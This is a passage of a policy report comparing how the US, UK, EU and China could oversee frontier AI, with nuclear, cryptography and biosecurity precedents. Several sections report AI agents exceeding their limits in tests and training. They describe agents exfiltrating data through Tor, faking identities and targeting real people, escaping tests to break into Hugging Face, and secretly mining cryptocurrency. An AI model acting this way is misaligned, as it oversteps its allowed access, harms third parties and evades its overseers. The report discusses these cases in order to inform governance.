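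Congress could pass a new law authorizing a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for what it took. CNBC's interviewer put Anthropic's value at almost $2 trillion in November, roughly twice the annual defence budget. The government would get the servers and the model weights, but researchers could resign. The government can also acquire part of a company by agreement, as it did in August 2025 with about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

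### Plans for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would be running some form of superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined the leading developers agreeing, under some pressure, to a joint effort with the government and the big cloud companies, rather than a military takeover. The arrangement would resemble the way Boeing and Lockheed Martin build aircraft for the Pentagon. A few hundred researchers would work at a secure site, and the president would have ultimate control. In November 2024, a commission advising Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

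Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a US government project to build superintelligence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They thought China would sabotage an American attempt to build a decisive weapon, beginning with spying and cyberattacks and perhaps ending with missile strikes on data centres, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and wanted governments to rely on it as a deterrent, while keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and other hostile groups. Under their plan, the state needs better intelligence and tighter controls on chips, but it does not need to own the developers.

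Deterrence of this kind only works if each side can tell when the other has gone too far. Satellites can easily spot data centres but can't detect a better training method, so a government might attack over a false alarm or miss a real breakthrough. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that espionage can reveal much of what satellites cannot.

The latest official plans are more modest and do not take control of any developer. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which combines the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with companies' AI models. The June memorandum extends it to national-security work.

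### Would state control be safer?

Security is the strongest argument for a government project. RAND's researchers concluded in 2024 that companies could not yet keep out the most capable states without help. A single guarded site would also be easier to defend than several offices. But the state could provide much of that help without ownership. The June memorandum already offers willing companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and joint security research. Government control would not guarantee security, given the reported intrusions into CIA and FBI systems.

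A single project would also have one person who could stop it. At present, a developer that pauses to fix a dangerous model may lose ground to a rival, so it has a reason to test less. Merging the American companies would remove that pressure between them, but it could easily increase the pressure to race China, which would see a military programme instead of private companies selling software. Supporters reply, correctly, that Beijing already sees a race, but an openly military project would make it harder for either side to agree to slow down.

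The most serious objection to a government takeover is that it could concentrate power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, but advanced AI might do much of their work. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that centralising development would make it easier for a small group to gain extreme power, while its effects on security and on the race with China are uncertain. Against this objection, Aschenbrenner argues that somebody will control the technology anyway, and that a president answers to Congress, courts and voters while a chief executive answers mostly to shareholders.

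He is right that private control has its own dangers, but the Anthropic dispute gives some reason to keep companies separate from the state. The Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Claude, Anthropic refused, and both sides' reasons came out in court. If the government had owned Claude, nobody would have had standing to sue over a usage policy, and the public probably would not have heard about the disagreement.

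Secrecy would weaken outside scrutiny in other ways too. People outside OpenAI found several of its incidents before the company acknowledged them. A secret project might classify such an incident and treat people as leakers for describing it. Inspectors general and congressional committees can examine classified programmes, but they have far fewer people than the outside world, and few of those people know how to study a model.

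A project of this size would need money and legal authority from Congress, so legislators could set conditions before it began. They could require several officials to approve access to the model weights, give outside scientists with security clearances a permanent right to inspect, and forbid domestic surveillance in terms that do not depend on how the executive branch interprets "lawful".

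## How do other governments divide the work?

British officials test many frontier models before release but cannot order a developer to do anything. The European Union can fine the same companies, yet in spring 2026 its officials had no access to the model that worried governments most. In China, the internet regulator must approve a chatbot before the public can use it, and much of that review is about politics.

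### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit on AI safety. Its staff were to test new models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

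In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a criminal-misuse team that works with the Home Office, and closer links with the defence ministry's scientists. Kyle said its work "won't change", which was roughly true of its tests for dangerous abilities, but its original remit had included bias.

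The new name gave the institute no new powers, although the government had said a month earlier that it intended to make the institute a statutory body. In a briefing for a debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library noted that ministers had still not published any AI safety legislation, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no change by September. The institute has, however, moved closer to the prime minister. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, broke up its parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

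No law backs the institute, so it depends on developers agreeing to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Kanishka Narayan (2025) called this "voluntary collaboration" and said the institute had tested over 30 models. Developers benefit because the institute finds weaknesses that they can fix before release.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this had never happened before, although OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked foreign testers from such models and that British testing had resumed by 12 October. A complete block is hard to reconcile with the Astra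 test. The reported White House request that companies hold models back until the American review was over would fit both accounts better.

Narayan, by then the AI minister, defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would have much less effect on research models that an American company never sells there. The American government could also still use export controls to stop the company from sending a model abroad.

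### MI5, GCHQ and the testers

The institute is a civilian body, but it works with the intelligence agencies. Its main technical partner on cyber defence is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) quotes Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, as saying that MI5, GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service MI6 work closely with the institute. He said part of the aim was to keep a "capability edge" over people who mean Britain harm.

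The institute can publish results more easily because it is outside the intelligence agencies, and it has published evaluations of named models, including Mythos Preview. Like the NSA, GCHQ still has a conflict of interest over software flaws, because it hacks foreign networks and also runs the British procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose.

MI5 has spoken about autonomous AI more openly than most security services. In October 2025, its director general, Ken McCallum, said his officers had to consider "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human control. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that AI could harm people without ever meaning to.

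A year later, after the summer's break-ins, he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which will work with the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. He gave more weight to biological weapons than to any other possible misuse of AI. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he treated the alignment problem as a separate danger, because people have never had to face "an actor which is smarter than we are". The centre's job is to assess threats; it has no authority over developers, and MI5 officers cannot arrest anyone.

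### The institute's own incident

British testers also lost control of agents. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agents had been targeting real people and organisations since 25 July. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. These actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not a reliable comparison of the two models, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

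The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need the instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led an agent to treat the task as impossible without going beyond its limits, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic pointed to the "deliberately permissive conditions".

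The institute's mistakes resemble OpenAI's. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and its staff had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved. But it told GitHub, the code-sharing site the agents had used, and published its account a week after the discovery, much sooner than some developers did. A reporting law that applied only to AI companies would not have covered this incident.

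### No British incident law

In March 2026, Narayan was asked how the institute systematically learns of AI incidents in critical infrastructure. He pointed only to its collaboration with developers (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to ask him which reporting rules covered incidents like the Hugging Face break-in (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

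On 12 October Narayan said the government would look at reporting of serious incidents and near-misses through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers". She said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that any reporting duty might fall only on victims, meaning operators of essential services. 10 Downing Street's later *We need to draw a line in the sand* does little to answer her objection. It says the bill will require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, and discusses the bill in relation to hospitals, energy, water, data centres and IT providers.

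Britain relies on general law for punishment. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires prosecutors to show that a person knew the access was unauthorised, so they would have much the same difficulty as American prosecutors if an AI agent broke into a system without anyone telling it to. The data-protection regulator can fine a company that fails to protect personal data, but many control incidents don't involve personal data.

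### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act of 2024, it supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others.

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, secure them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident narrowly, as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposed some private code might not qualify.

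A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, fills some of this gap. It gives companies five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the documents a company supplies are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the maximum fine for breaking the rules on these models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual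 turnover, whichever is higher.

Before August, Commission officials could only request access to AI models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that they had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access, while Britain's institute had already tested it. OpenAI had offered them GPT-5.5 Cyber. The new powers address the lack of legal authority, but the AI Office still needs skilled testers and computers secure enough to keep foreign spies from stealing a model. In May, a Commission spokesman gave no details of how the office would protect one.

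### What is left for Europe's security services

The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act does not change that. The AI Office therefore has no intelligence service of its own and depends on the intelligence that national services choose to share. If a foreign government placed a spy in a French AI company, French counterintelligence officers would handle the case. Police and prosecutors in each country investigate hacking.

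Some governments are also involved in testing AI. In 2025 France created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI, and put it under the joint direction of the economy ministry and the secretariat that advises the prime minister on defence and security. INESIA has closer ties to the security services than any EU body in Brussels does.

The split could slow an investigation. Under a separate EU cybersecurity law, NIS2, a large hospital that suffers a serious attack must warn its national authorities within 24 hours. If an AI agent was responsible, the developer would report to the AI Office, perhaps without knowing whose network the agent had entered. Somebody would then have to notice that the two reports described the same event.

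### China's regulator and its security ministry

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and much of AI. Jamie Horsley, a scholar of Chinese law, explained in *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) that the CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission, which gives it more political weight and less public accountability than an ordinary ministry.

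In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued interim measures on generative AI. A company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service it offers the public could influence opinion or mobilise people. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The first risk the standard lists is content that violates "core socialist values". The Financial Times reported in 2024 that CAC officials were also testing companies' models by putting questions to them directly.

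The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. This review would therefore not have covered a Chinese counterpart of the research models that attacked Hugging Face. A national framework published in September 2025 discusses people losing control of AI, but it is nonbinding guidance.

Rules issued by the CAC in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the CAC's provincial office. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour and must also tell the police. These deadlines are much shorter than any in Europe or the United States, but the rules are written mainly for the organisation whose network is affected. The CAC and other regulators can suspend a service, and since January 2026 the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million,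 in the most serious cases.

The Ministry of State Security, which handles both foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, was not among the seven bodies that issued the 2023 measures, but it has other ways to get information from companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Chinese rules of 2021 also require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded that these reports reach bodies connected to the security ministry. If AI agents begin finding flaws in large numbers, Chinese spies may therefore see many of them before manufacturers have released fixes.

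The Chinese state also treats AI researchers as something to protect from foreign governments. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek had required some employees to hand over their passports. The Counter-Espionage Law also lets the security ministry bar citizens from leaving if it thinks their departure could endanger national security. American officials have no comparable power over an engineer who has broken no law. Such limits make it harder for foreign spies to recruit Chinese researchers, but they also keep those researchers from meetings where they could compare safety problems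 with colleagues abroad.

### How each handled the incidents of 2026

| | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models? | AI Security Institute, if developers agree | Developers and outside experts; the AI Office can step in | Developers, then the CAC, before public launch |
| Who receives incident reports? | Nobody has a general right to them | AI Office from developers; national authorities from victims | CAC, and police for critical infrastructure |
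| Who may punish? | Prosecutors and the data-protection regulator, under general law | The Commission, by fine or withdrawal | CAC, police and other regulators |
| How close is the tester to the intelligence services? | Civilian, but a regular partner | Distant, since these services are national | Separate from the security ministry, which can demand companies' help |

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their first break-ins before telling the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In November, however, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some later cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

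Virkkunen confirmed on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Accounts differ on when it first asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* puts this in October, while ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen describing specific questions sent on 6 November. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings in December or January, though a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

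The British government could not compel a company to answer such questions, but it contributed evidence from its own failed test. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. He had been alarmed by a letter from the institute saying that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He was also alarmed by a cyberattack, apparently by people using AI tools, that had just taken some of the work and pensions ministry's services offline.

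There is little public evidence of how Chinese regulators reacted to the American break-ins. Chinese developers have also had incidents. *Let It Flow*, a paper posted at the end of 2025 by a team linked to Alibaba, describes an agent that opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either, and the team learned of it from a firewall alert. Chinese rules did not clearly require the team to tell a regulator.

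The Commission is the only one of the three authorities known to be preparing a case against the American developers, and it may not win. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI did not plan to release the models involved. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as he said happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 gives this reading some support, because it mentions risks from a model's development as well as its sale. But OpenAI has a second defence, because the July break-in happened three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. If the courts reject the official's reading, European law will leave unreleased models about as unsupervised as they are in Britain and China.

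## What do nuclear physics, cryptography and biology teach?

American officials have tried to control dangerous knowledge before. In nuclear physics, Congress gave them sweeping powers. In cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, they had little legal power and relied on persuasion and pressure. In biology, they mainly decide who may handle certain germs.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

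Physicists began keeping secrets before any official told them to. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and in April 1940 American researchers agreed not to publish papers that might help Germany build a bomb. But their silence became a clue when a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed in early 1942 that the leading names in the field had disappeared from American and British journals. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to start work on a uranium bomb at once, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

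Insiders gave away much more. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom British officials had vetted, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence while he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that developed it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of that design. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* that without spies the Soviet Union would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to build a bomb.

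*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. In one of them, Toby Ord argues that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. He expects the main ideas to leak even if security is as tight as it was at Los Alamos, which would leave rivals close behind and little time for safety research.

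Congress acted after the atomic bomb had been used and the war was over. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon proposed a law to let scientists share basic research freely and restrict only technical processes. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada broke over the next two months, and his committee dropped the distinction between research and processes.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* covered both materials and information. It made the government the owner of all fissionable material, such as plutonium, and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that the data could be published safely. A person who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced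 to death if the jury recommended it.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes that the law could be read to mean that nuclear weapons information is "born secret", no matter who comes up with it, as quoted by Physics World. On that reading, the information is secret even if no official has marked it so. The government has occasionally acted on it. The last time it classified nuclear information that private citizens had produced by themselves was in 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021).

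The act also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people before they could see restricted data, and to investigate every violation of the act. Under the current U.S. Code, the federal personnel office carries out the ordinary checks, and the FBI handles cases in which someone's loyalty is in doubt.

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that secrecy may have contributed to this indirectly. Its effect is hard to measure because the government controlled information and materials at the same time. The controls on materials probably mattered more, since the basic physics has been in textbooks for decades, while enriching uranium still takes a large industrial plant that other governments can often find. The senators who wrote the act did not expect secrecy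 to last. Their committee's report called the secrets "matters of science and engineering that other nations can and will discover".

The act also damaged America's alliance with Britain. British scientists had helped build the bomb, but the new restrictions shut Britain out of most American nuclear work. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and the two countries did not resume close cooperation until 1958. The White House took a similar but smaller risk in 2026, when it reportedly delayed British testers' access to new AI models.

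A similar law for AI would apply to information that is already public, since the basic methods of modern AI are in published papers and running on ordinary computers. In 1946 nearly all the technical information about the bomb was already secret, so Congress was only continuing the wartime rules. A ban on "all data concerning" advanced AI would cover much of computer science, including work that hospitals and banks depend on.

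### The Oppenheimer hearing

The FBI had known for years that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos, had Communist friends and relatives. The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed those ties in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. By then Oppenheimer had made enemies by opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

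The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and held a closed hearing in April and May 1954. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed on what it heard to the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who wanted him out. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because he lacked enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners confirmed the result on 29 June, a day before his clearance would have run out. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision, saying the commission had broken its own rules.

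The government would have been just as secure if it had let the clearance lapse. It lost one of its best scientific advisers, and other scientists learned that an official could bring up their old friendships if they gave unwelcome advice. The same could happen at AI companies that accept government vetting. An employee who thinks a model is unsafe, or objects to a military use of it, might keep quiet if the officials who want the model can also revoke their clearance.

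### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In the best-known test of nuclear secrecy, the US government asked a federal court in 1979 to stop *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, from publishing Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had worked it out from public sources and interviews.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that stopped the magazine from publishing the article. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would also need a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. His main reason was what he called a "disparity of risk". A mistaken injunction could be corrected later, but mistakenly allowing publication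 might lead to nuclear war.

This reasoning is familiar from debates about AI. Its weakness is that it favours censorship even when publication is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe is so much worse than a censored article. Warren considered the probability of catastrophe when he discussed industry and dead ends, but he did not say how low it would have to be for the magazine to win.

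The injunction lasted about six months. The government dropped its case after other newspapers published the information, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from Morland's article.

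The case cost the magazine and its co-defendants about $250,000 in legal fees. An investigator for the defence found detailed reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, so the government reclassified the reports and closed the library, according to EBSCO. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he replied with an opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read. Physics Today's *The Conundrums of Atomic Secrecy* raises the possibility that the government leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. Its decision to go to court showed foreign weapons scientists that his ideas had merit.

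### The NSA and the academics

Cryptography is the closest precedent for a security agency trying to restrain private researchers without clear power to do so. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on codes. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The next year Ronald Rivest and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a practical system, now called RSA.

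The NSA mainly worried that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, and that published research might help them attack American codes. It had known of the RSA technique for about five years and still considered it secret. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public".

The NSA started with the researchers' funding. In April 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of this work, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptography. The foundation's staff had already checked and found no such directive. In 1980 the House committee also found "no law, policy or regulation" that supported the claim.

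In July an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, giving only his home address, wrote to the engineers' association organising a conference on codes. He warned that presenting the papers might break weapons export rules. A Senate inquiry later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative, but the researchers could not know that then. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that he could legally go ahead. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the lawyer added that if a court found him guilty, "we can't go to jail for you". Hellman presented his students' work for them, and nobody was prosecuted.

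The NSA did have one clear legal tool, the patent secrecy order. In 1978 it used one to stop George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, from discussing an encryption device he had designed. A group of inventors in Seattle received another for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, officials withdrew both orders within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already been published. But he had approved the scrambler order himself when his staff could not agree, on the principle that the agency should "err on the side of national security" in doubtful cases.

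Inman then asked for authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Commission had over nuclear information. His lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a new board keep research on codes secret for up to five years. Violators would have faced five years in prison. The NSA's history calls the bill "basically dead on arrival". Congress and the Carter administration both wanted less Pentagon control over trade and universities.

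### Voluntary review of papers

Inman failed to get a law, so he negotiated. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group of researchers, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because members without security clearances could not judge how much secrecy was needed. It proposed that authors send the NSA their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain any objection as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, only two of them chosen by the NSA. Submitting a paper and following the advice would both be voluntary.

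Davida was the only member to vote against the voluntary system. He feared that it would lead to a compulsory one, and he doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that would help break a real code. Hellman voted for it, although he had been one of the agency's loudest critics.

The system did little harm. Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) reports that the NSA had by then reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and that it settled both cases to the authors' satisfaction. The agency also helped to lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, who thanked it for the help.

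It is much less clear whether the system protected any secrets. The NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper could slip through and undo everything. This fear was reasonable, since the agency had read Rivest's grant application before he developed RSA and had not noticed anything important. A law review note, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concluded that voluntary review had failed. Inman recalled that the system lasted about a decade and then fell apart because businesses had found so many uses for encryption.

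Wallerstein also explained why other fields should not expect the same results. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, most of them knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject at least as well as they did, and very few papers caused it any concern. AI research has grown far too large to work the same way. But there are only a few frontier companies, and the NSA could talk to all of them in one room.

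The administration also relied on persuasion in 2026, when it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their work on breaking encryption. No law is known to have required them to agree, just as none had bound Hellman. But a company is in a weaker position to refuse than a tenured professor, because it sells to the government and needs officials' goodwill on exports. It also keeps most of its research secret, so the public may never hear about an unreasonable request, whereas Hellman had newspapers on his side because he wanted to publish.

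### Weaker standards and the Clipper chip

The NSA had more success with technical standards, which most companies adopt without question. In the 1970s the government chose an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and other businesses used to protect their data. The NSA helped IBM strengthen the design against clever attacks but wanted to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key was 256 times easier to find by brute force than a 64-bit key.

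In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it. His denial was misleading at best, and declassified documents later gave critics good reason to distrust the NSA's advice on other standards. By 1998 a civil-liberties group could spend less than $250,000 to build a machine that broke a message encrypted with the standard in under three days.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but allow the government to decrypt them. Each chip would have its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police or FBI agents with legal authority to tap a phone could collect both halves and listen. The FBI supported the plan because it feared that criminals would use encryption to defeat wiretaps. The NSA, which had designed the chip's secret algorithm, was more concerned with foreign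 communications.

Companies had little reason to build the chip into their products, since foreign customers would not buy a telephone that American officials could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the chip did not even guarantee officials access. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip's key to investigators, and the receiving chip checked the block with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try false blocks until one passed, then make a call that investigators could not decrypt. Hardly anyone except the government bought the devices, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

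Meanwhile, the government was investigating Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado. In 1991 he had released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The Customs Service led the inquiry rather than the FBI, because the law treated strong encryption as a weapon that nobody could export without a licence. Prosecutors would have had to show that Zimmermann was responsible for copies that other people had sent abroad. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export, though exporting the same code on a disk required a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without explaining why.

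Four years later the government lifted most controls on exporting encryption software. Online shopping required encryption, and foreign companies were selling it anyway. Inman has since changed his mind. Foreign governments adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared, and the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter convinced him that weak security in private companies could do serious damage. He told Stanford Magazine that in hindsight he would have been more interested in how quickly researchers could make good encryption available.

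Open-weight models are the closest AI parallel to Zimmermann's encryption program, because they are as hard to recall once released. But encryption mostly protects its users, and its main danger is that those users include criminals and spies. A model that can find flaws in software can be used to protect a hospital or to attack one, so a government has a better reason to ask who gets it first than it had with encryption.

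### Checks on people who handle germs

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The United States already had rules on shipping dangerous pathogens between laboratories, introduced after a white supremacist, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by mail in 1995. But no federal agency knew everyone who had these pathogens.

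Within weeks Congress barred several groups from possessing listed pathogens, including people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. A June 2002 law required laboratories to register and the FBI to check everyone who would have access to the pathogens. The FBI mainly searches databases for a person's fingerprints, criminal record and immigration status, and does not usually interview colleagues.

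If the FBI was right about who sent the anthrax letters, such a check could have done little to stop them. The bureau concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. Ivins had no criminal record, and he kept his access to dangerous pathogens until late 2007, so he evidently passed the FBI's new check too. He had also helped the bureau analyse the evidence.

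A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that his medical history should have disqualified him, and that the Army had his permission to examine it but did not. The laboratory's entry records also showed that he worked alone at night unusually often just before the letters went out, but investigators noticed this only years later. Both findings support David Feith's advice that AI companies should watch employees' conduct and access. In 2012 the government added continuing assessments for people who work with the most dangerous pathogens.

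The case against Ivins never went to trial, and doubts remain. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. The FBI had earlier spent years pursuing another government scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest". The Justice Department cleared Hatfill and agreed to pay him about $5.8 million.

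The new rules also made research more expensive. In 2010, Beatrice Dias and colleagues studied publications on anthrax and Ebola and found that more scientists entered these fields after 2002, but that each paper cost two to five times as much. The rules caused only part of the increase, because Congress had also greatly increased spending on defence against germ weapons, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money often spends some of it badly.

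No one can tell how many attacks the checks have prevented, though they probably keep out some people with obvious warning signs. An AI company could use similar checks for staff who can copy model weights, but the Ivins case suggests that the person with the most dangerous access may have a clean record and the full trust of investigators.

### Two prosecutions, then outreach

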